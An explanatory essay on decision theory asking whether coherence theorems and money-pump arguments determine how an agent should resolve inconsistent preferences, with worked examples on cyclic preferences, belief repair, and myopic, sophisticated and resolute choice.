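# Whether coherence theorems determine how an agent resolves inconsistent preferences

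## What do coherence theorems and money-pump arguments establish?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, company or machine, should choose given what it wants and believes. An agent's preferences can be inconsistent. For example, it may prefer one option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, so that no ranking of the three fits all of its preferences. Theorists have two main tools for such cases. They use representation theorems to work out when a single numerical scale can describe all of an agent's preferences, and money-pump arguments to try to show that an agent whose preferences fit no such scale could end up paying for something it could have kept for free. Both tools bear on whether an agent's preferences are consistent. Whether either one also determines how an agent should resolve inconsistent preferences is a separate question,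 which depends on exactly what each proves.

### Preferences and the four axioms

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines preferences using one relation, "at least as preferred as", written X ≿ Y. An agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not. It is indifferent when both hold. When neither holds, it has a preferential gap, meaning that it neither ranks one option above the other nor regards them as equally good. Adding a small bonus to one option usually distinguishes indifference from a gap. Someone indifferent between two ten-dollar prizes will prefer whichever one gains an extra dollar, whereas someone who cannot compare a career in music with a career in law will probably still be unable to compare them if the lawyer's pay rises by a dollar.

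An agent compares prospects, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. A final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. XpZ denotes a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The standard theory consists of four axioms.

- Completeness: for any two prospects, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. The agent has no preferential gaps.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. A coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but who prefers three lumps to one, breaks this axiom if taste is all she cares about.
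- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose someone prefers a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, and also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The later pair is just the earlier pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each side, so the preference should not have flipped.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y and some other lottery between them is worse. A person who would like a second candy bar but would not accept any risk of sudden death to get it, however tiny, breaks this one.

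John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern tied axioms of this kind to a numerical scale in 1944. Their theorem runs in both directions. If an agent's preferences over prospects with finitely many outcomes satisfy all four axioms, then there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome o a number, such that

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)·u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of o in prospect X. Each sum is an expected utility. Conversely, if such a function exists, the preferences satisfy all four axioms. This converse is the easy half. Any two numbers are comparable and "at least as great as" is transitive among numbers, which gives Completeness and Transitivity. Replacing Y with X in a lottery changes its expected utility by p times the difference between the two, so the sign of the difference stays the same, and that is Independence. And as p approaches 1 or 0, the value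 of XpZ approaches that of X or of Z, which gives Continuity.

An agent is coherent in the strict sense if some utility function represents its preferences in this way. Such a function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all four axioms, whether or not the agent ever calculates anything. The theorem establishes only this equivalence. It involves no trades, exploiters or losses, and its proof gives no reason to obey the axioms.

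### A cycle and what it costs

In one example, an agent chooses between three plans for a building. Full costs 100, uses sound materials and destroys a small pond on the site. Pond costs 101, uses the same materials and spares the pond. Cheap costs 90, uses poor materials and destroys the pond. If the costs of two plans differ by more than 10.5, the agent takes the cheaper plan. Otherwise it takes the plan with the better features.

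| Comparison | Difference in cost | What decides | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond and Full | 1 | Features | Pond ≻ Full |
| Full and Cheap | 10 | Features | Full ≻ Cheap |
| Cheap and Pond | 11 | Cost | Cheap ≻ Pond |

These preferences form a cycle, Pond ≻ Full ≻ Cheap ≻ Pond. No utility function can represent them, because it would need u(Pond) > u(Full) > u(Cheap) > u(Pond), which would make u(Pond) greater than itself.

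Suppose the agent has Cheap and a trader offers swaps for a fee of 0.1 each. The agent pays to swap Cheap for Full, because Full has better features and costs only 10.1 more, including the fee. It pays again to swap Full for Pond, and a third time to swap Pond for Cheap, because Cheap still costs 10.9 less after the fee. The agent is back at Cheap but 0.3 poorer, and the trader can start again. This is the basic money pump. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published an early version in 1955, in which a university dean leads a new professor around a cycle of three job contracts and takes a bribe at every step.

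The threshold mechanism comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which calls it a lexicographic semiorder. One dimension has priority, but only when the difference along it is large enough to count. In his example, an employer picks the more intelligent of two applicants unless their scores are within three points, in which case the employer picks the more experienced one. This rule is sensible when the scores are unreliable. Tversky also described a car buyer who adds power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, each at a price that seems negligible. The total rises from $2,089 to $2,593, and the buyer finds that he would rather have had the plain car.

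Tversky tried to produce such cycles in the laboratory, using five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps as the prize fell. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and tested the eight whose early choices suggested they might form cycles. Six of them chose intransitively, nearly always where the rule predicted it. It is less clear how far the result generalises. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that it stayed controversial because Tversky's statistics did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report that early replications agreed with him but later research cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. The building example holds however common the rule is among people, provided an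 agent could reasonably follow it. Tversky himself doubted that following it was irrational. He argued that weighing every feature of every option takes a lot of effort, and that a shortcut that usually gives the right answer may be worth using as long as nobody has set up the choices to exploit it.

### The premises behind a pump

Given Tversky's doubt, the step from "this agent could lose 0.3" to "this agent is irrational" needs support. Gustafsson thinks the step is sound and lists five premises it requires. First, an agent with a strict preference must be willing to pay at least a little to act on it. Second, what the agent should choose at any point must depend only on the options still open to it. Third, it must be irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. Fourth, the series of offers must be possible. Fifth, if a set of preferences would force an agent into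 irrationality in some possible situation, those preferences must be irrational in every situation. Gustafsson uses this last premise to answer the complaint that such traders hardly exist, since he thinks rationality should not depend on the luck of never meeting one.

Gustafsson adds that the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, since losing to someone with better information is not evidence of inconsistent preferences. The three swaps above do not meet this condition, because an agent that looked ahead could stop partway. He therefore builds a different money pump for agents with foresight, using assumptions about how they predict their own later choices. Whether such agents can avoid the pump by planning is one of the main disputes in the field.

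Even if the classic money-pump argument succeeds, it covers only cycles of strict preference, not other failures of transitivity, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. The coffee drinker, for example, has only one strict preference, three lumps over one, so no cycle of trades would have her paying at every step.

Gustafsson has two ways of closing the distance. One is to worsen an option slightly and let the small loss break the ties. Suppose A ≻ B ≻ C and the agent is indifferent between C and A. Take A⁻, a version of A that is worse by a cent but still better than B. If the agent is indifferent between C and A, it should prefer C to A⁻, and now B ≻ C ≻ A⁻ ≻ B is a strict cycle. The difficulty is the word "should", since that inference is itself a special case of Transitivity, as Gustafsson acknowledges. His other way uses three gambles on three events:

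| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | B |

If A ≻ B, while B is at least as preferred as C and C at least as preferred as A, then gamble 1 is at least as good as gamble 2 in every event and better in one. The same is true of gamble 2 compared with gamble 3, and of gamble 3 compared with gamble 1. Under a dominance principle, a gamble that is never worse than another and sometimes better is preferable, so preferences among the three gambles form a strict cycle. Mongin objected to an earlier version of the construction on the grounds that the value of an outcome may depend on the event in which it occurs. His example is a climber who can barely tell neighbouring mountains apart. If she turns out to be very fit, she finds every climb equally dull, and if she is badly unfit, she finds them all equally horrendous.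 She has a strict preference only in the remaining event, so the cycle of gambles never forms. Mongin concluded only that the argument does not apply to everyone, not that it is invalid.

Gustafsson's money pump for Transitivity assumes Completeness, his pump for Independence assumes both, and his argument for Continuity assumes all three. His case therefore depends largely on a separate and disputed pump for Completeness. Without that pump, he can still argue that if each option in a series is at least as preferred as the next, an agent must not strictly prefer the last to the first. For Continuity he claims only something close to a money pump. An agent that ranks prospects by the chance of the very worst outcome, and considers the next worst only to break ties, satisfies the other three axioms and violates Continuity, yet no series of trades leads it to a sure loss. So even on the account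 of the most thorough defender of money-pump arguments, the threat of a sure loss does not by itself force an agent to maximize expected utility.

Dutch-book arguments apply similar reasoning to beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds individually acceptable, given its degrees of belief, but that together guarantee it a loss. For example, an agent that assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain will regard 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. Buying both costs $1.20 and returns $1 in either case. Dutch-book arguments support the laws of probability as a standard for degrees of belief, but they don't constrain which outcomes an agent prefers.

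### The dispute over "coherence theorems"

Writers on AI safety have often conflated these results. A common claim is that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denied this in his 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, where he examined the usual candidates in turn. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, and the later theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey, are representation theorems and do not involve dominated strategies. Dutch books and Cox's theorem concern degrees of belief. The Complete Class Theorem, a result about policies for acting on observations, does involve dominance, but its proof assumes complete and transitive preferences.

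Among several replies from critics, one offered a small theorem as a counterexample. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move from any state of the world to any other, and it never loses money overall on a round trip. If it would pay to go from the first state to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to return from the third to the first; otherwise the three prices would add up to a loss. The theorem is correct, and the agent in the building example fails its condition. Thornley accepted the theorem but answered that it rules out only cycles. The critic had already noted that giving the agent a price for every move assumes Completeness.

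Another critic proposed adding money pumps for Transitivity and Completeness to the Complete Class Theorem, to support the two axioms its proof assumes. Thornley replied that the money pump for Transitivity establishes only that preferences contain no cycles, and that an agent with preferential gaps can avoid being money-pumped by following a suitable policy. Others objected to the terminology. One complained that every theorem has conditions, and that refusing to call a result a coherence theorem for that reason is like telling people who study the impossibility theorems about voting that those are not real theorems.

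Little of the mathematics is still in dispute. The critic with the small theorem came to agree that no coherence theorem exists on Thornley's definition, but still found the definition strange. The remaining disagreement is about what follows from the theorems without added premises, and Thornley is right on that point. Leaving out those premises matters because a capable agent might not satisfy them, especially Completeness.

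Gustafsson argues that cyclic preferences are irrational, but predicting that an agent will stop having them requires further assumptions. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) sets out roughly what these are. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority, so a cycle that no trader ever exploits could last indefinitely. The prospect of loss must also move the agent towards consistency, rather than towards the conclusion that losing money is fine.

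### Small concerns and narrow margins

The four axioms don't limit how much an agent may care about anything. For example, an agent might score each plan by subtracting its cost, adding 15 for sound materials and adding 2 for sparing the pond, and maximise the expected score. It would score Pond at −84, Full at −85 and Cheap at −90. The pond is a weak term in this agent's preferences, meaning a concern with a small weight that may enter into many comparisons. The agent is coherent, and would remain so if the pond's weight were 0 or 200.

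A weak comparison, unlike a weak term, is a single preference between two options that an agent holds by a small margin. This agent's preference for Pond over Full is a weak comparison because its margin is only one point. If the weight on ponds fell from 2 to 0.9, the comparison would reverse, but the weak term would survive, and the agent would still spare a pond wherever doing so gave up less than 0.9 points. A weak comparison also need not involve a weak term. In the original cycle, the margin can be measured by the largest fee the agent would pay to make a swap. It would pay up to 9.5 to move from Full to Pond, but no more than 0.5 to move from Cheap to Full, and a little less than 0.5 to move from Pond to Cheap. By that measure, the preference that protects the pond is the strongest of the three, and one of the two weak ones, Full over Cheap, has nothing to do with the pond. Showing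 that weak comparisons tend to give way therefore doesn't show that weak terms do.

The trader needed all three preferences to get the agent back to Cheap at a loss, so reversing any one of them would break the cycle. Does the demand for coherence determine which one the agent should give up? The question matters for AI because Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, and others think these arguments imply a pressure on advanced systems to become more consistent. If a system starts with conflicting preferences, including some small concern for human beings, whether that concern lasts may depend on which preferences the system gives up.

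## Why does inconsistency not reveal which preference should go?

In the building example, reversing any one preference in the cycle Pond ≻ Full ≻ Cheap ≻ Pond breaks the cycle, and each reversal gives a different ranking.

| Preference the agent reverses | New ranking | What it builds | Fate of the pond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond ≻ Full | Full ≻ Cheap ≻ Pond | Full | Destroyed |
| Full ≻ Cheap | Cheap ≻ Pond ≻ Full | Cheap | Destroyed |
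| Cheap ≻ Pond | Pond ≻ Full ≻ Cheap | Pond | Spared |

All three repairs stop the money pump. Suppose the agent has Cheap and the trader makes the same three offers as before, for a fee too small to affect any of the new rankings. An agent that ranks Full first pays once to leave Cheap, then refuses further trades. One that ranks Cheap first refuses the opening offer. One that ranks Pond first pays twice and keeps Pond. Two of these agents pay fees, but all three end up with the plan they like best, so none has paid for something it could have kept for free.

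The preference for Pond over Full survives in two of the three rankings, though the agent builds Pond in only one. If Cheap ranks first, the agent still prefers Pond to Full, but that preference affects its choice only when Cheap is unavailable. Counting the preferences that survive a repair can therefore overstate how much influence the concern behind them keeps.

Requiring the agent to change as few preferences as possible doesn't settle which one should go. There are six ways to rank three plans without ties. The three missing from the table each reverse two of the agent's original preferences, so this principle excludes them, but the other three are tied at one reversal each. The agent could break the tie by giving up its weakest preference, as some methods for fitting a utility function to inconsistent choices in effect do. Measured by the largest fee the agent would pay, the weakest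 is Cheap over Pond, so the pond would narrowly survive. If the agent's threshold for cost differences were 10.4 instead of 10.5, the weakest would be Full over Cheap, at 0.4 against 0.6, and the agent would build Cheap. In any case, the rule that the weakest preference should go is an extra premise, because the money pump works equally well against all three preferences.

### What Yudkowsky's examples leave open

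The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of coherence arguments, is explicit about this limit. His essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a diner whose preferences among three pizza toppings form a cycle, and who ends up a penny poorer with the same slice of pizza. "We haven't said how I ought to sort out my inconsistent preferences," Yudkowsky writes. He notes that at least six consistent orderings of the toppings would avoid the loss, and more if the diner can be indifferent between toppings. (With ties there are 13.)

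Another of his examples bears more directly on weak terms, because it concerns how much weight to give a good. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than she started with. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most two. If she valued an orange at five apples, she would make the first trade and refuse the others. If she valued it at three and a half, she would refuse all three. Either value would prevent the loss, and so would a much higher or lower one. Consistency requires Alice to have some rate of exchange between apples and oranges, but it doesn't determine whether oranges matter to her a great deal or hardly at all.

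Even consistent choices may not determine an exact weight. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Subject to some caveats about large, indivisible expenses, the administrator must act as if a life had a consistent price, since otherwise he could reallocate money and save more people. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every one above $600,000, and no options fall in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000. The argument also doesn't determine whether he should count a ten-year-old's life as equal to a seventy-year-old's.

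The essay comes closer to recommending a repair in its discussion of the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that violates Independence. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss, with one side of the coin paying nothing. A trader can charge such a person a penny to switch to the riskier gamble before the toss and, if the toss goes well, another penny to switch back.

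The person could become consistent by choosing the safer gamble both times or the riskier gamble both times. Yudkowsky's advice is to ask whether the extra $4 million would improve her life at least one-ninth as much as the first $1 million. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of 1 + d. The 90% chance of $5 million is better than the sure million if 0.9(1 + d) > 1, which holds exactly when d > 1/9. Halving both sides gives the condition for the other pair, so the same answer settles both choices. This is a sensible way to resolve the conflict, but it relies on her own view of what the money would do for her. She could not work out d from losing two pennies to the trader or from the axiom she violated.

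### Gaps and cycles

An agent's preferences may fail to form a complete, transitive ranking because some are missing or because some conflict. These two problems require very different fixes. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that an agent with transitive preferences can always fill in missing ones without giving up any it already has. *Szpilrajn, Arrow and Suzumura* states the theorem as "every quasi-ordering has an ordering extension". A quasi-ordering is a transitive relation in which each option is at least as preferred as itself, but which may contain gaps. An ordering is a quasi-ordering with no gaps. An extension keeps every existing comparison and keeps every strict preference strict. Without the condition on strict preferences, the theorem would be trivial, because an agent could extend any preferences by declaring all its options equally good.

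The proof fills one gap in the agent's preferences at a time. If the agent has not ranked X against Y, it puts X above Y and adds whatever preferences Transitivity then implies. This could create a conflict only if the agent's preferences already placed Y at or above X, in which case there would have been no gap between them. The agent repeats this step until no gaps remain, though infinite sets of options require a further axiom from set theory. Szpilrajn's original result covered strict relations, but *Suzumura-consistent relations*, an overview of later work, explains that it also holds when options can be equally good.

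In 1976, Kotaro Suzumura showed that a set of preferences has an ordering extension if and only if it contains no cycle of "at least as preferred" comparisons in which at least one is strict. To see why such a cycle rules out an extension, suppose X ≿ Y, Y ≿ Z and Z ≻ X. Any transitive ranking that keeps the first two comparisons must put X at least as high as Z, so it cannot also keep Z strictly above X. If there is no such cycle, the agent can add everything that follows from its preferences by Transitivity without weakening any strict preference, then apply Szpilrajn's theorem to the remaining gaps.

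In the building example, suppose an agent prefers Pond to Full and has no view about how Cheap compares with either. It can rank Cheap at the top, in the middle or at the bottom and still prefer Pond to Full. Now suppose the agent holds all three preferences in the cycle. No ranking preserves them all, so it has to give one up. If it drops only one and keeps the other two, it must reverse the dropped preference to reach a complete and transitive ranking. For example, an agent that drops Cheap ≻ Pond but keeps Pond ≻ Full and Full ≻ Cheap can complete its ranking only by putting Pond above Cheap.

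Suzumura's condition also covers cases that the basic money pump misses. The coffee drinker's cycle contains only one strict preference, three lumps of sugar over one, but no complete and transitive ranking can include all three of her attitudes. She could start to care slightly about a difference she cannot taste, or stop preferring three lumps to one, and here too the theorem doesn't determine which she should do.

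An agent must also choose how to fill gaps in its preferences. Andrikopoulos (2017) studies families of ordering extensions that have nothing in common except the original preferences. If the agent has only ranked Pond above Full, the rankings Cheap ≻ Pond ≻ Full and Pond ≻ Full ≻ Cheap form such a family. Both place Pond above Full, but they order every other pair differently. The agent can therefore keep every strict preference it had and build either Pond or Cheap, depending on how it fills the gaps. When preferences are over lotteries, it may also be possible to describe the gaps with several utility functions instead of one. Unlike an agent with a strict cycle, though, an agent with gaps can fill them without giving up any strict preference.

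### Wide-scope and narrow-scope requirements

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem in general terms. John Broome's *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006) discusses requirements of rationality, such as not having contradictory beliefs and not intending something you believe to be impossible. Many of these requirements are conditional, and their meaning depends on where the word "requires" goes. For example, someone might believe she ought to see a doctor but not intend to.

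- On a narrow-scope reading, if she believes she ought to see a doctor, then rationality requires her to intend to see one. The only way for her to comply with what rationality now requires of her is to form the intention.
- On a wide-scope reading, which Broome favours, rationality requires that *if* she believes she ought to see a doctor, she intends to. She can satisfy this by forming the intention or by giving up the belief.

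Transitivity also has wide-scope and narrow-scope readings. On the wide-scope reading, an agent must not prefer X to Y and Y to Z while failing to prefer X to Z, and it can comply by changing any of the three attitudes. On the narrow-scope reading, an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z. The narrow-scope reading seems to determine which attitude should change, which money pumps do not, because it keeps the first two preferences fixed and requires the third to fit them.

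The narrow-scope requirement, however, demands too many changes when preferences form a cycle. Pond ≻ Full and Full ≻ Cheap require the agent to prefer Pond to Cheap. Full ≻ Cheap and Cheap ≻ Pond require it to prefer Full to Pond. Cheap ≻ Pond and Pond ≻ Full require it to prefer Cheap to Full. If the agent obeyed all three at once, it would reverse every preference and end up with another cycle, Pond ≻ Cheap ≻ Full ≻ Pond. If it obeyed only one, it would break the cycle, and the other two requirements would lapse because each depends on the preference it had abandoned. The result would then depend on which requirement the agent acted on first.

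Whichever scope Transitivity has, an agent violates it by preferring X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z. Broome holds more generally that whether a person is fully rational does not depend on the scope of the requirements, a thesis that Fink examines at length in *The Property of Rationality*. If Broome is right, an inconsistent agent can't work out how to become fully rational just from knowing what a fully rational agent is like.

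The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks this focus on states is the mistake. In his view, rational requirements govern processes, meaning the ways people respond to a conflict among their attitudes. The woman who believes she ought to see a doctor can reason from that belief to an intention to go. She can't sensibly reason from the fact that she doesn't intend to go to the conclusion that she has no need to, which would be rationalisation. Based on this difference, Kolodny proposes that a requirement on how to respond to a conflict between two attitudes has wide scope only if a person could reason from the content of either one to dropping the other. Defenders of wide scope have replied that one way out of a conflict may well be better than another, but that a requirement can forbid the conflict without specifying which.

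Whoever is right about the doctor, Kolodny's test doesn't show which preference to drop in the building example. An agent could reason that Pond is better than Full and Full better than Cheap, so it should stop preferring Cheap to Pond. It could equally reason that Cheap is better than Pond and Pond better than Full, so it should stop preferring Full to Cheap. Neither argument is more of a rationalisation than the other. The doctor case is asymmetric because a belief about what one ought to do and an intention to do it play different roles, whereas the three preferences in the cycle are attitudes of the same kind and stand in the same relation to each other.

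An agent can have a reason to change one preference rather than another if it has more than bare preferences. Suppose it also judges that sparing the pond is worth the money, and prefers Cheap to Pond only out of habit. Then its preference conflicts with its judgement, much as the woman's lack of intention conflicts with her belief, and Kolodny's argument favours changing the preference. The same goes for a preference that rests on a mistake, such as an outdated price for Cheap. But in these cases the reason to change that particular preference comes from the judgement or the corrected fact. If the agent's judgements about which plan is better also formed a cycle, it would face the same problem with them.

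Reasoning also faces a more basic limit because inference, in the ordinary sense, adds attitudes rather than removing them. In *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (2019), Dietrich, Staras and Sugden formalized Broome's account and asked whether reasoning can give people transitive preferences. They distinguish consistency requirements, which forbid certain combinations of attitudes, from closedness requirements, under which a person must have whatever attitudes follow from those they already have. An agent that infers Pond ≻ Cheap from its other two preferences has a new preference that contradicts an old one, and it still has to drop something. Even if incoherence gives the agent a reason to reform, which Grace doubts, the inference alone does not determine what it should drop.

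### Repairing degrees of belief

The same problem arises with beliefs, where it is easier to measure. Suppose someone believes a claim to degree 0.9 and its negation to degree 0.3. She will pay $1.20 for a pair of bets that together return $1, so she is sure to lose $0.20. To avoid this loss, she needs degrees of belief that add up to 1, and there are infinitely many such pairs.

She might look for the pair that adds up to 1 and is closest to her current beliefs, 0.9 and 0.3. If she measures distance by adding up the squares of the changes, the closest pair is 0.8 and 0.2, which takes 0.1 from each belief. If she rescales, dividing each belief by their total of 1.2, she gets 0.75 and 0.25. The smaller belief loses a third of its value in the first case and only a sixth in the second. Rescaling also gives the closest pair if she measures distance by relative entropy, which information theorists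 use and which depends on the ratios between numbers. Adding up the absolute sizes of the changes doesn't single out one pair. Every pair from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 is equally close, so the smaller belief might lose as much as two-thirds of its value or nothing.

One could try to use accuracy to choose between these measures. Suppose she scores each pair of beliefs by a penalty for its distance from the truth, where t is her degree of belief in the true statement and f is her degree of belief in the false one. She could use a squared penalty, (1 − t)² + f², or a logarithmic penalty, −ln t + (t + f − 1).

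| Beliefs in the claim and its negation | Squared penalty if true | Squared penalty if false | Logarithmic penalty if true | Logarithmic penalty if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.100 | 1.300 | 0.305 | 1.404 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.080 | 1.280 | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.288 | 1.386 |

Moving to 0.8 and 0.2 makes her more accurate under the squared penalty whether or not the claim is true, but less accurate under the logarithmic penalty if the claim is false. Rescaling makes her more accurate under the logarithmic penalty either way, but less accurate under the squared penalty if the claim is true. Each repair is guaranteed to improve her accuracy only under the penalty that led to it, so she still needs a reason to prefer one penalty.

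Sometimes she'll have better information to go on than a measure of distance. If 0.9 came from careful study and 0.3 was a hasty guess, she should probably keep the 0.9 and lower the 0.3 to 0.1. As with the agent that prefers Cheap out of habit, the right revision depends on where the attitudes came from.

An example with more than two numbers is even more like the building example. Yudkowsky gives three prices that can be restated as beliefs about the weather. Someone assigns probability 0.6 to rain, 0.7 to a match being cancelled if it rains, and 0.2 to both rain and a cancellation. The last number should be the product of the other two, 0.42. Because it isn't, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit of at least $1 by trading ten $1 tickets at each price. The person can fix the problem by raising 0.2 to 0.42, lowering 0.6 to about 0.29, or lowering 0.7 to about 0.33. Each change removes the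 bookmaker's guaranteed profit, but they lead to quite different expectations about rain and the match.

Making beliefs coherent can even reduce a small one to zero. Suppose exactly one of three explanations for a fault must be true, and an engineer believes them to degrees 0.7, 0.5 and 0.05. These add up to 1.25, so she would pay $1.25 for a bet on each explanation, although the three bets together return only $1. If she rescales her beliefs, they become 0.56, 0.4 and 0.04, and she still takes the least likely explanation about as seriously as before. If she moves to the nearest coherent beliefs by squared distance, they become 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and she rules that explanation out. With either method, she would now pay exactly $1 for the three bets.

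## Can an agent avoid exploitation without changing its preferences?

Each way of repairing the cycle in the building example requires the agent to give up one of its three preferences. The agent might instead keep all three and protect its money by changing how it makes a series of choices. A myopic agent treats each choice as the only one it will ever make. A sophisticated agent predicts what it would do later and takes that into account now. A resolute agent adopts a plan at the start and carries it out, even when it would have chosen differently without the plan.

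### One trader, three agents

Suppose the agent has Cheap, and the trader again offers to swap Cheap for Full, then Full for Pond, then Pond for Cheap, for a fee of 0.1 per swap. The offers stop as soon as the agent refuses one, and the agent knows all of this in advance.

A myopic agent knows what offers are coming but ignores this when it chooses, so it accepts all three and ends up with Cheap, 0.3 poorer.

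A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, which means working out the last choice first.

- At the third offer, it would have Pond at a total cost of 101.2, and could swap it for Cheap at 90.3. The difference of 10.9 is above its threshold of 10.5, so it would accept.
- At the second offer, taking Pond would therefore lead to Cheap at 90.3, while refusing would leave it with Full at 100.1. The difference is only 9.8, so features decide and it would keep Full.
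- At the first offer, the choice is between Full at 100.1 and Cheap at 90. Features decide again, and it accepts.

The agent pays one fee and stops at Full. It prefers Pond to Full, but it turns Pond down because it expects it would then swap Pond for Cheap. The result depends on which option it starts with. If it had started with Full and the trader had offered the same cycle of swaps, it would have stopped at Pond, the only outcome that spares the pond. If it had started with Pond, it would have stopped at Cheap.

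A resolute agent can plan to accept the first two offers and refuse the third. It ends up with Pond, having paid 0.2. When the trader offers Cheap, the agent refuses, although it prefers Cheap to Pond.

### Money pumps for agents with foresight

Many philosophers came to think that an agent with foresight could avoid the money pump, and Wlodek Rabinowicz had argued for this view before he found a counterexample. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) describes a trader who repeats any offer the agent refuses. There are still three rounds, but refusing no longer ends the series and only leaves the agent one swap behind.

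In the last round, the agent accepts the offer, since it prefers what it would get and no more offers will follow. In the second round, if it has Full, accepting leads to Cheap and refusing leads to Pond, so it accepts. If it still has Cheap, accepting leads to Pond and refusing leads to Full, so it also accepts. In the first round, accepting leads to all three swaps and Cheap at 90.3, while refusing leads to two swaps and Pond at 101.2. It prefers Cheap, so it makes all three swaps and returns to Cheap, knowingly losing 0.3. Rabinowicz proved that the same happens with cycles of any length and any number of rounds, provided the fees are never large enough to reverse a preference.

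The weak point is backward induction's assumption that the agent would go on choosing rationally after a mistake. An agent that has just chosen irrationally has some reason to doubt this. Gustafsson shows how such doubts could stop the pump. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepted Full in the first round, it would then wrongly refuse Pond twice and be stuck with Full. It should refuse the first offer, because the two remaining rounds will then take it to Pond. Accepting Full would therefore be a mistake, so the agent expects to choose wrongly only after an earlier mistake, and its expectations are consistent.

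Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed this weakness by having the trader ask for the money first. Their version is known as the upfront money pump. In the building example, the agent starts with Cheap and faces this decision tree:

```
Offer 1: pay 0.1 to keep Cheap and end the offers
├── accept: Cheap, 0.1 poorer
└── refuse: Offer 2: swap Cheap for Pond
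            ├── accept: Pond
            └── refuse: Offer 3: swap Cheap for Full
                        ├── accept: Full
                        └── refuse: Cheap
```

The swaps in the second and third offers are free. At the third offer, the agent would take Full, since it prefers Full to Cheap. At the second, it would therefore choose Pond now over Full later. At the first, it is therefore choosing between Cheap at 90.1 and Pond at 101. The difference is 10.9, so it pays the trader 0.1 for the plan it already had. It could have kept that plan for free by refusing all three offers.

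This argument uses the usual premises of a money-pump argument, including that the agent has full knowledge of the offers. It also assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, and that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to stay rational, at every point it can reach without making an irrational choice. This last assumption is weaker than the one used in the persistent trader's pump, because here every choice that follows from backward induction ends the series.

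Gustafsson and Rabinowicz use the weaker assumption in a proof by contradiction. Suppose it is rational to refuse the first offer. Then the agent reaches the second offer still rational and still trusting itself. Suppose it is rational to refuse that one too. Then the agent expects to take Full at the third offer, but it prefers Pond to Full, so refusing the second offer was not rational. It would therefore take Pond at the second offer. But it prefers Cheap at a fee of 0.1 to Pond, so refusing the first offer was not rational either. The proof does not depend on what the agent would do after a mistake.

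The loss can be large. In a longer version, the offers go around the cycle many times, and each costs a cent more than the next. The agent accepts the first offer and pays over $1 million for what it already had. The agent in the building example could lose money this way because it looks only at differences in cost, which stay the same when every plan becomes more expensive by the same amount.

One might object that paying 0.1 at the first offer is sensible, since the agent can't make its later self refuse Pond and Full. Gustafsson agrees that the choice is rational given the agent's preferences, but he criticizes those preferences because they prevent the agent from securing Cheap for free.

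### Sticking to a plan

A resolute agent can escape both pumps. For example, it can plan to refuse every offer and keep Cheap without paying anything. The main defence of this approach is Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). McClennen argues that agents who violate the axioms of expected utility theory need not choose a plan that is sure to turn out worse than another available plan. He says the agents who typically do so are myopic. In *Connections*, a later chapter, he presents resolute choice as an answer to the problem of how an agent that evaluates options in a non-standard way can still act consistently over time.

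McClennen argues on practical grounds that a resolute agent does better by its own standards. In the first series of swaps, the sophisticated agent gets Full and the resolute agent gets Pond, which both prefer to Full. But the argument works only if the agent can stick to its plan. McClennen accepts this, and says that the case against sophisticated choice fails if agents can't carry out their resolutions.

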